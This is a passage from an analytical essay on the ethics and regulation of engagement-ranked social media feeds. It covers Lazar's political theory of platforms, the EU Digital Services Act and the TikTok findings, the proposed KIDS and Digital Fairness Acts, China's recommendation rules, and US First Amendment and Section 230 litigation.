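A better defence is that companies test rankings on users all the time, and that testing a change is safer than imposing it on everyone. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues (2019) found that people often objected to an experiment comparing two policies even when they did not object to either policy alone. Their objection looks like a mistake, and a norm against all unannounced testing would leave companies knowing less about the harm they do.

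Requiring consent for every test also has a drawback, because the results may not apply to people who didn't take part. Very few of those invited to the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments agreed to join. A sensible norm would depend on what the company expects to happen. A general notice with a way to opt out could be enough when the company has good reason to think the two feeds it is comparing are equally good for people. If it wants to learn whether a feed makes people sadder, it should ask them first and tell them the result.

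### The holder of public power

Lazar thinks companies that run feeds resemble governments, because they make and enforce the rules under which people communicate. Lazar imagines an authority that chooses a community's language, monitors how people use it and can update it at any time, to show why such a company can't just avoid interfering. That authority would share responsibility for whatever the language made easy or difficult to say. Telling it to respect free speech would give it little guidance, because people could be equally free to speak under countless versions of the language.

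When publishing costs almost nothing, attention is the scarce good, and dividing it among equals is a question of justice. Lazar adapts the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, which Rawls applied to jobs. Under Lazar's version, a speaker's chance of reaching an audience may depend on talent and effort, but not on race or other morally irrelevant facts. A ranking trained on past engagement can easily fail this test, because a good newcomer has no record. X ranks some new posts from smaller accounts higher, which is a small step towards passing the test, whatever the company's reason.

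A just feed would serve its audience's interests in knowledge, joint action, entertainment and being treated as equals. Lazar gives some priority to disadvantaged groups, so that their feeds don't serve these interests less well than other people's. He also allows trade-offs between the interests of speakers and audiences but doesn't say at what rate, so an engineer can learn from his theory what to aim for but not how much weight to give each interest.

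The account is more specific about harm that no single user causes. Lazar describes a man trapped in a tank that will flood if a switch flips. A thousand people each press a button with a 0.001 chance of flipping it. Hardly any of them makes a difference, yet the chance that he drowns is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. In a second version, each button adds a litre of water, and 700 litres will drown him. A thousand mildly contemptuous posts about one person can do harm in the same way. Banning each author would be disproportionate, so Lazar would have the company make the posts less visible. The company, like the tank, combines their effects.

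A chronological feed orders posts without judging their content, and Lazar grants that this is more respectful of users as equals. But it leaves users to do their own filtering and gives up the chance to direct attention to abuses of power. Giving people whatever they prefer also fails, in Lazar's view, partly because the platform has helped to form those preferences.

### Who may choose a feed's values

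A wise and fair ranking could still be illegitimate if the wrong people imposed it. Lazar doesn't think users authorise a company's choices by signing up, because leaving cuts them off from the network and one person's consent can't excuse harm to someone else. Democratic governments have a better claim, but a healthy public debate has to be able to criticise them.

Lazar proposes that elected governments set a broad mandate and stay out of daily decisions. An independent public body like the BBC could carry out the mandate, as could private companies if their profits no longer depended on engagement. Until then, a company that tries to rank content justly may have temporary authority because it is competent and nobody better is available. This concession is risky because companies are likely to judge themselves competent.

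Users could help decide directly what a feed should measure. *Building Human Values* suggests doing this through user juries and groups of the various people a feed affects, though it says neither method is well developed. It also finds no widely agreed process for choosing values or settling conflicts between them.

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, shows why voting alone can't provide such a process. Suppose 100 users fall into three groups and score three possible feeds from 0 to 10.

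| Feed | 60 users | 30 users | 10 users | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 0 | 450 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 1 | 520 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 400 |

Suppose feed A wins a majority vote, feed B has the highest total score, and feed C is best for whichever group does worst. Someone has to choose among these rules before counting the scores, and also decide which feeds to compare and whether people who don't use the platform get a say. *Building Human Values* concludes that such methods can't excuse designers from making moral choices.

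Lazar warns of "participation theater", in which a company advertises its democratic intentions but controls the agenda and the outcome. He thinks Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of its content decisions, has produced some good judgments, but Meta decides what the board may consider and how to carry out its rulings. In 2022 Meta also had more than 6,000 people from 32 countries deliberate about bullying in virtual reality. Meta again chose the topic and didn't have to follow the participants' advice. A company could show that it meant to share power by promising in advance to adopt a jury's decision on one important question, such as how much a predicted comment should count in ranking posts.

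### Users, schools and advertisers

Social norms can also put pressure on a feed from outside, most simply through what people share, because each share spreads a post and adds to the data used for ranking. A timely reminder makes it easier to keep a norm of reading before sharing. In 2020 Twitter began asking people who were about to share an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first, and it reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt.

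A student who wishes nobody used a platform still gains little by quitting it alone, so norms about whether to use a platform work best when a group adopts them together. American parents who sign the Wait Until 8th pledge promise not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same school grade have signed.

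Many schools restrict phones, so no pupil has to be the only one offline, but the benefits may end with the school day. Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools and found that those at restrictive schools spent less time on social media during school hours, but not less overall, and their mental well-being was no better. The study was observational, so the schools may have differed in other ways.

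Advertisers have more direct power than users because they pay. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest against its handling of hate speech, but Facebook has millions of advertisers, and its revenue from July to September was still 22% higher than a year earlier. An industry group called the Global Alliance for Responsible Media set common standards for the content that advertisements should not appear beside. The group closed in August 2024, days after X sued it for organising a boycott. Its standards protected brands, but a platform could follow them and still rank an insulting post first, as long as it kept advertisements away from that post.

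### What *Better Feeds* asks for

*Better Feeds* turns some of these ideals into instructions for both product designers and lawmakers. Its 16 contributors include academics and people who have worked inside platforms. They want companies to rank content for "long-term value to users", meaning what people would want on reflection, and they require evidence that users have expressed such wishes.

In their view, the best evidence is what users choose in their settings. Where few people use settings, a company can look at which accounts users follow, survey a sample and predict everyone else's answers, or ask a small group to deliberate at length. Followed accounts are less reliable evidence than they seem, because in the experiment on X the algorithm itself led people to follow more accounts of conservative activists.

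Moehring and colleagues also suggest using surveys of regret to test a company's claims. They cite a 2024 Harris poll in which almost half of Generation Z users regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer regretted YouTube or Netflix. This resembles the finding that many students would rather nobody had Instagram. The poll doesn't show whether ranking is at fault or, if it is, which rankings are.

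The table compares the main demands with what companies do.

| Demand | Practice | How outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the ranking's data sources and weights | In March 2025 most companies listed signals without weights; X has since published its weights | Partly, with test accounts; confirming that the published code is in use takes an auditor |
| Publish how the company measures long-term value | No disclosures in March 2025 | Independent surveys of users |
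| Publish the measures used to judge product teams | No disclosures in March 2025 | Only an auditor with access to internal records |
| Offer a choice of feeds and honour users' settings | Alternatives are mostly chronological or not personalised, and often hard to find | Test accounts |
| Run holdout experiments for at least 12 months and publish the results | Some companies run long holdouts, but few results are public | An independent auditor |

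In *Better Feeds*, Moehring and colleagues would let companies report only which quarter of the ranked list each weight falls in, because raw numbers are hard to interpret and companies may call them trade secrets. With about sixty weights, as on X, each quarter would contain about fifteen. Readers could learn that copying a link counts for more than a like, but not whether it counts for twice as much or forty times as much. X now discloses more about its weights than *Better Feeds* asks for.

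Companies' voluntary promises are usually vaguer. The Inspired Internet Pledge, which Pinterest launched in 2023, commits its signatories to "tune for emotional wellbeing", but outsiders could not tell whether a company had broken that promise. A promise to publish the result of every 12-month holdout, good or bad, would be much easier to test. Such holdouts also put people in a year-long experiment, usually without their knowledge, so the case for a general notice and an opt-out applies to them as well.

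Duties about actions are easier to check than duties about motives or effects. Anyone with a test account can press "not interested" on twenty football clips and count how many more appear. Regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people about their experiences online without data from the platforms. But nobody outside a company can see whether it chose a ranking out of loyalty. Moehring and colleagues also warn that a company could judge its teams by one set of measures and publish another.

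Effects on people are even harder to measure. *Building Human Values* suggests that the only reliable way may be to run experiments on the platform, which requires the company's cooperation. Outsiders are also losing access to simpler evidence. In November 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute reported that researchers could get less and less data on public posts, while platforms were selling it. The institute has since moved towards legislation, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Modular Legislative Components to Help Spur Algorithmic Feeds that Put People First* describes its set of ready-made components for bills.

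## Legal duties in the European Union and China

Some of what *Better Feeds* recommends is already compulsory in the European Union. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain how they rank content. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess the harm their ranking might do and offer an alternative to it. The DSA has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for very large platforms and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

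### Explaining the ranking and offering another

Article 27 requires all but the smallest companies to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. This means stating which criteria matter most in choosing what a person sees and giving the reasons for their relative importance. If a company offers a choice of rankings, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the screen where the ranked items appear.

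A company doesn't have to publish its weights. In the earlier example of a calm and an angry post, suppose a share counts for 10, a comment for 3 and a like for 7. The angry post scores higher, at 0.89 to 0.86. If a like counts for 8 instead, the calm post scores higher, at 0.96 to 0.94. The company could describe both formulas in the same words, by saying that shares count most, then likes, then comments.

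Under Article 38, very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess characteristics such as someone's interests or behaviour. This version doesn't have to be chronological or the default. When TikTok introduced its version in 2023, it showed videos that were popular locally and around the world. Users who turned off profiling therefore still got videos selected on the basis of other people's engagement.

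The choice also has little effect if the app does not save it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled on a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling but returned users to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. The court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feed easy to select and to keep it selected.

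### Risks to minors and to society

Article 28 requires platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The Commission published non-binding guidelines on this duty in July 2025. According to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), the guidelines recommend turning off autoplay and push notifications by default, and keeping minors away from features aimed mainly at engagement, such as endless scrolling.

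Articles 34 and 35 apply only to very large platforms and search engines. Each year, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, which are society-wide dangers in four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including children's rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being

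They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, such as changing the recommender. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit.

The third group could cover much of the harm to public debate that critics attribute to ranking. But the act doesn't define a negative effect on civic discourse or specify what a feed should be compared with to detect one. A company could cite the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, in which a chronological feed left political attitudes unchanged, and report that its ranking poses little risk. That assessment would be poor, because the experiments couldn't detect changes in what politicians and newspapers post. The act also covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so a company can't wait for proof.

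The Commission has opened cases that involve politics. In December 2024, after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election, it began investigating whether TikTok had done enough to stop people from manipulating its recommender during elections. That case mainly concerns manipulation by outsiders, not how the ranking affects debate when no one manipulates it. In January 2026 the Commission extended a case against X to cover the risks of the platform's recommender. By the end of 2025 it had imposed only one fine on a platform under the act. That fine, €120 million on X, concerned misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

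### The two findings against TikTok

The Commission has gone furthest in its case against TikTok, which has 170 million users in the EU. It opened proceedings on 19 February 2024 and has since issued several preliminary findings, which set out the case TikTok has to answer but do not decide whether it broke the law.

One such finding, on 6 February 2026, concerned addictive design. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission argues that constantly rewarding people with new videos puts them into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use and weaken self-control. It also argues that TikTok's risk assessment ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night.

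The other, on 6 November 2026, concerned what the Commission calls the "rabbit hole" effect. The more a person interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* lists sadness, isolation and body image as subjects where this can be harmful. If a girl keeps watching videos about weight loss, the system treats that as a sign of interest, whatever her reason for watching.

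| | Addictive design, February | "Rabbit hole" effect, November |
|---|---|---|
| Features at issue | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender | The recommender's response to watching and liking |
| Why TikTok's own measures fall short | Time limits are easy to dismiss; parental controls take time and skill to set up | Efforts to vary the feed don't reduce repetition enough; "not interested" may not change the feed |
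| Changes the Commission wants | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks (including at night) and adapt the recommender | Rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time, make controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly |

The changes in the last column come from the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

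In the Commission's version of a "rabbit hole", the videos can stay equally mild, whereas researchers studying YouTube looked for sequences in which each video was more extreme than the last. Officials told Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, that they had deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including clips about what someone eats in a day. They argue that such videos do harm through repetition. TikTok therefore can't defend itself by pointing to the weak evidence for political rabbit holes, but the Commission still has to show that the repetition causes harm and doesn't merely follow from people's existing troubles.

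Outsiders can't yet check the central claim in the way that other researchers could check the audits of Twitter and YouTube. Investigators examined about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists and obtained internal documents, but officials are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which is a sensible precaution during an investigation.

TikTok may have relevant evidence. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had excluded a control group of about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death can't show what the feed caused, but comparing the control group with other users might show whether the changes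 helped. The Commission's demand for regular testing raises the same ethical problem, because a company can test a safety measure this way only by withholding it from some users.

TikTok rejects both findings. In February it called them a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of the platform and promised to challenge them by every available means. In November a spokesperson said the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users had direct and intuitive control over what they saw.

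Neither finding has yet led to a decision. TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok an amount that depends on the gravity, duration and recurrence of the breach, according to IT-Online. The case could also end in a settlement. In December 2025 the Commission closed the part about advertising transparency by accepting binding commitments from TikTok.

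### Could a feed work without viewing time?

Officials described the November finding as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The demand to stop using viewing time concerns a central input to such a system, because everyone who watches a feed that plays one video after another produces viewing time, while most people rarely press a button.

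The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what people explicitly say they want, but, as with survey answers, the company would have to predict most of those wishes from behaviour. For example, TikTok could replace expected viewing time in its value model with the probability that a user would ask for more videos like this one. Past viewing time would be among the most useful data for that prediction, so viewing time would still affect the feed after being removed from the formula. The Commission would have to decide in its final decision whether this counts as "disabling" it.

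Following explicit preferences can also cause harm. A teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more videos about dieting, and a feed that followed her request would do what the Commission objects to. The change would most help people who linger on videos they would rather not see.

### The KIDS Act

The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired its rule on recommenders. The proposal's best-known provision would bar children under 15 from opening their own accounts on social networks and video platforms that pose certain risks, although parents could set up restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, limited to one hour a day. Having a recommender that uses profiling would be enough for a service to count as risky. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* ("The planned EU KIDS Act"), concludes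 that every platform with a large audience would meet at least one of the risk criteria, and stresses that the proposal regulates almost entirely how services work, not what they contain.

Article 9 would forbid designs that are "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, lists the main examples:

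- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications designed to pull minors back
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- pressure to return regularly or lose some benefit

The word "likely" means that regulators would have to show what a feature probably does, without having to prove that anyone at the company intended to manipulate users. But the harm this article covers is compulsive or excessive use, so it would not apply to a feed that changed a teenager's opinions in ten minutes a day.

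*EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Article 10 would require recommenders to give "primary weight" to preferences that minors state explicitly. Recommendations based on implicit signals, such as how long a minor watches something, would be off by default. Companies could not use personal data from outside the service or suggest content that becomes risky through repetition, and they would have to evaluate their systems by quality, safety and mental health. The ban on risky repetition would apply even when a teenager asks for dieting videos.

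Giving stated preferences "primary weight" could have less effect than it seems if a minor turns the implicit signals back on. Suppose she has asked for football, and every football video gets 10 points for matching that request. Expected viewing time adds 0.9 points to one football video and 0.4 to another. Because both get the same 10 points, expected viewing time determines which one she sees first. A regulator would have to check how much each signal changes the order of the feed, not only its weight.

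These protections would apply to every user unless the company has established that they are over 18. Adults who never prove their age would therefore get the feed designed for minors, so this could be the most far-reaching of the proposed rules on ranking. It could also push many adults into age checks.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree to the proposal before it becomes law. The Commission is still gathering feedback.

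### The Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, would extend some protection to adults. It would replace the EU's general law on unfair commercial practices and add new rules for digital services, including social media, games and shops. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

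The definition resembles the one in the KIDS Act. Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using an app many days in a row, and some interactions with AI. But the consequence is much milder, because companies could keep these features as long as they let people switch them off.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign network European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this leaves users to do the work. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default for everyone. The Commission rejected this option partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted to opt in to such features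 rather than opt out. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations are rarely typical, so it is weak evidence of what most users want.

Evidence on defaults supports the objection better. Far more people keep a default than choose the same setting themselves, as with Meta's hidden like counts, so an off switch that users have to find would probably change little. The same inertia is a reason for caution about turning autoplay off by default, since many people who enjoy it and have no trouble stopping would be left without it.

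A company could instead ask each user to choose, with neither option preselected. Most participants in *Digital Addiction* limited their own use after a survey guided them through the tool. Ordinary users would surely respond less than these volunteers, but the result suggests that people use such controls far more when asked to choose.

Domínguez de Olazábal also fears that, as with cookie banners, companies will make the controls so tiresome that people blame the law. The proposal partly addresses this by banning deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note a separate ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. These provisions would stop a company from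 hiding the off switch, but not from leaving the feature on by default.

Two other provisions could matter more for ranking. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The DSA already has a similar rule for platforms. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", a term that consumer law has mostly applied to choices such as purchases. A practice that keeps people scrolling when they would otherwise have stopped could then be unfair even if they spend no money.

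It is unclear whether the order of posts counts as part of an interface, or whether a feature with an off switch can still be illegal manipulation. Domínguez de Olazábal wants lawmakers to settle the second question so that companies can't use the switch as a defence. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases affecting much of the EU. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, but Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it.

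### China's rules on recommendation

China banned addictive recommendation earlier and in broader terms. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and three other government bodies issued rules on algorithmic recommendation that took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 8 forbids companies from using algorithms that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively. Article 18 forbids using recommendations to get minors addicted to the internet.

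Article 17 of China's rules requires companies to offer every user either recommendations that don't rely on personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendation off. If a user switches it off, the company must stop immediately. The EU guarantees a choice about personalised recommendations only on very large platforms. Chinese companies must also let users select or delete the labels the system has attached to them. This is close to Ashton and Franklin's suggestion that a recommender should show users what it has inferred about them.

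China's rules also explicitly govern public discourse. Companies must uphold "mainstream values", spread "positive energy" and show approved kinds of information in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending topics. Companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the regulator.

Most information about enforcement in China comes from the regulator and the companies. In August 2022 the regulator published its first list of registered algorithms, with short descriptions of all 30. From November 2024 to February 2025 it ran a campaign requiring platforms to inspect their own systems for problems including addiction and "information cocoons", a Chinese term similar to "filter bubbles". In 2025 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, said publicly that it ranks videos with a standard value model, so the ban on inducing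 addiction evidently does not rule out ranking by engagement in practice.

Fines under the rules range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). The regulator also has stronger powers: it can summon executives and order a service to stop posting new content. In September 2025 it disciplined Xiaohongshu, Weibo and Kuaishou for filling their trending lists with celebrity gossip. There seems to be no independent study of how many people use the off switch, or of whether the ban has reduced compulsive use.

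### Time spent, opinions and tastes

The European rules that would change ranking most directly target compulsive use and harm to minors, partly because these problems are easier to demonstrate. A regulator can measure how long children spend on an app after midnight, and *Digital Addiction* shows that people would pay to limit their own use. Effects on political opinion are smaller and harder to attribute to a feed, and people disagree about which of them are bad.

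The man in the earlier example who came to enjoy being angry about politics is an adult, and he uses the app for as long as he wants, which is half an hour a day. The KIDS Act would not protect him if the company knew his age, and he has no reason to press an off switch. The Digital Fairness Act might apply if someone could prove that the feed manipulated him into continuing to use it. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI, but only if it materially distorts a person's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. None of these laws treats the change in what he wants as a harm in itself.

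The DSA could cover his case indirectly, if the feed affected enough people in this way to damage civic discourse. In practice, the Commission would have to define healthy discourse before it could fine a company for harming it. China's rules avoid that difficulty by letting the state decide what people should see, which is far worse for public debate than most of the harms critics attribute to engagement ranking.

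Article 35 already lists testing and adapting recommenders as a way to reduce risks. Without prescribing any opinions, the Commission could press companies to run and publish the year-long holdout experiments that *Better Feeds* recommends, and to use them to measure political hostility and changes in taste as well as time spent. People could then debate the effects of a particular feed using evidence that only the company can collect at present.

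## Legal duties and free-speech limits in the United States

Two laws would make it harder for an American regulator to bring a case like the European Commission's against TikTok. The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents governments from restricting speech without a strong justification, and it protects companies as well as people. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. How far either law protects a ranked feed depends on whether ranking is the company's own speech, a neutral service for other people's speech, or a product that can be defective.

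| If ranking is | First Amendment | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own speech | Protects ranking against most regulation | Gives no immunity, according to one federal appeals court |
| A service for others' speech | Protects ranking less, or not at all | Blocks most lawsuits over what the feed recommends |
| A product | Allows safety rules that don't target a message | Allows lawsuits over the design, but not over users' posts |

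Suppose a feed shows a boy a video of a dangerous stunt, and he injures himself copying it. If recommending the video was the company's own speech, Section 230 doesn't block his parents' lawsuit, but the company can still raise the First Amendment as a defence. If the company only passed on a stranger's video, Section 230 probably ends the case. The parents might instead blame the autoplay feature that kept him watching until 3 a.m., which is a complaint about the product, regardless of who made the videos.

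Companies have reason to describe ranking as their own speech when a state regulates it, but as a service for others when a parent sues. Justice Clarence Thomas has complained that they claim responsibility for their websites when doing so brings constitutional protection, but deny it when it could make them liable.

### Curated feeds as speech

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove, demote or label users' posts. The Texas law banned doing so because of a post's viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts because those courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority also wrote that Facebook and YouTube are expressing themselves when they use their own standards to decide which posts appear in their main feeds and in what order. It compared them to newspaper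 editors and parade organisers.

Texas had argued that its law would produce a better balance of opinions. The majority replied that a state "cannot prohibit speech to improve or better balance the speech market". Four of the nine justices did not join this part of the opinion, partly because they thought the Court did not need to decide the question yet.

In a footnote, the majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained why such feeds might be different. If people decide to remove posts supporting some candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their editorial choice. But an algorithm that just shows each user whatever it predicts they will like may not express anyone's view.

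Real feeds combine responses to the user with the company's own judgments in a single score. In a value model, the predicted likes and shares are based on the user's behaviour, while a clickbait penalty reflects the company's view of what deserves promotion. A court therefore has to decide whether the whole score is speech or only part of it.

### Recommendations and Section 230

Section 230 protects platforms only for information that someone else provides. In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, used *Moody* to narrow that protection. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died imitating a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged viewers to make themselves pass out. TikTok's feed had recommended the video to her. Her mother sued, and a lower court had dismissed the case under Section 230.

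The appeals court reversed much of that decision. It reasoned that if a curated feed is the company's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the company's own speech under Section 230, so the immunity doesn't apply. The court decided only that the mother could pursue her claims about the recommendation. At this stage it had to assume that her account was true, and it did not find TikTok responsible for the death. It added that TikTok might have been in a different position if Nylah had searched for the video herself.

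*Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, by the law professor Goldman (2024), makes the main objection to the ruling, that it effectively repeals Section 230 in that circuit. Almost every website has to arrange its users' posts somehow, so treating the arrangement as the site's own speech could leave little of the immunity. The court's inference is also weaker than it looks. A newspaper expresses itself by choosing which letters to print, but other people still write the letters. Congress could have meant to protect websites when they make the same kind of choice, and the Third Circuit acknowledged that several other appeals courts had read the law that way.

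Some supporters of the result also dislike the reasoning. McBrien (2024) wrote *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a group that favours regulating feeds, and thinks the court was right to let the claims proceed. But recommendations become harder to regulate the more readily courts call them speech. The reasoning could also block some lawsuits. If only an expressive feed loses its immunity, a company that promotes whatever gets clicks, without applying any standards, might keep it. The Third Circuit did not have to resolve this problem because TikTok had accepted that the feed in the complaint was like those in *Moody*.

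Judge Paul Matey, who agreed with only part of the decision, read Section 230 as protecting TikTok for hosting the videos, but not for knowingly distributing and recommending videos that it knew could be harmful. A court applying this reading would look at what the company knew and did, and would not need to decide whether its algorithm's recommendations were a form of expression.

Other courts may be moving in the same direction. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* describes opinions by two judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, that would exclude personalised algorithms from Section 230's protection. These opinions are not binding, and AEI regards the trend as dangerous. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to hear an early appeal by Meta in a large group of addiction lawsuits. According to Law360's *Meta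 Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court held that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but doesn't protect a company from being sued. Companies may therefore have to go through a trial before an appeals court considers the defence.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Many plaintiffs try to avoid the dispute about recommendations by suing over design. They argue that a platform is responsible for features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, whatever people watch, just as a carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes. The Ninth Circuit allowed an earlier claim of this kind in 2021, when it let parents sue Snap after a fatal high-speed crash over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling. The parents' complaint concerned the filter, which Snap had built, and did not depend on what picture the user took.

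In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable, on a claim about their platforms' design, for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. It awarded $6 million. The Associated Press's *YouTube joins appeal for verdict that faulted them for social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found YouTube had designed its platform to hook young users. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July.

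The sum is trivial for either company, but a thousand such awards would total $6 billion. The verdict is less significant as evidence about ranking. A civil jury uses evidence about one person to decide whether a company probably harmed that person. This jury considered whole apps, so its verdict doesn't show how much of the harm came from the order of the posts. The verdict is also compatible with studies that find little average effect, since an average can hide serious harm to a few people.

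The design theory doesn't help every plaintiff. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive claims by four school districts against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that the court agreed the districts could not sue for negligence or nuisance over children's mental health.

### New Mexico

New Mexico's case against Meta began with the company's public statements. A jury found that Meta had hidden the full extent of the harm its apps did to mental health and imposed $375 million in penalties. Most of the argument about ranking doesn't apply to this claim, because Section 230 doesn't cover a company's own statements about its safety, and the First Amendment gives little protection to a business that misleads its customers.

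The state also argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, an old legal concept covering harm to a whole community's health or safety, such as pollution. On 6 August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid agreed that Meta had contributed to a mental health crisis among the state's young people. He ordered the company to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026). With the earlier penalties, the total is $942 million. He also ordered five years of safety measures for teenagers (Sinkewicz, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*, 2026).

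New Mexico also wanted changes to the recommender. The judge found that Meta's platforms had helped cause a crisis but, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), did not order any such changes because they could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. The measures the article describes are mostly about age, such as better tools for detecting users under 13 and a portal where schools can report them. The Piñon Post is a small local outlet that relied partly on CNBC's reporting, so its account of the order is less certain than the size of the payment. Meta has said it will appeal.

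### California's law on personalised feeds

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024 (SB 976) bars companies from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Act defines a feed as addictive if it selects or orders users' posts even partly based on information about the viewer or their device. The Act exempts search results, private messages and posts from creators the user has expressly asked to see, so a chronological feed of followed accounts is legal.

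Companies must also let parents limit time on a personalised feed, with the limit set to one hour a day by default, and make a non-personalised feed the default. Until the end of 2026, the law applies only to users the company knows are minors. From 1 January 2027, companies must treat every user as a minor unless they have reasonably determined that the user is an adult.

SB 976 restricts personalised feeds, whether or not they rank by engagement. Suppose a girl has a 0.9 probability of finishing a dance video and a 0.2 probability of finishing a football video, while the averages for all users are 0.3 and 0.5. Her personalised feed would put the dance video first. A feed that used only the averages would put the football video first, and it would comply with the law even though it also ranks by engagement. A company would need her parents' consent to rank videos by how likely she would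 be to call them worth her time, even though that feed would be designed to serve her better rather than to hold her attention.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, sued to block the whole law. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let most of it stand. The court said that some personalised feeds may be expressive, but that this depends on how each one works, and that NetChoice had not shown that the law would be unconstitutional in enough cases. It blocked a rule hiding like counts from minors because it considered the rule a restriction on particular content, which a state can impose only if nothing less restrictive would protect children equally well.

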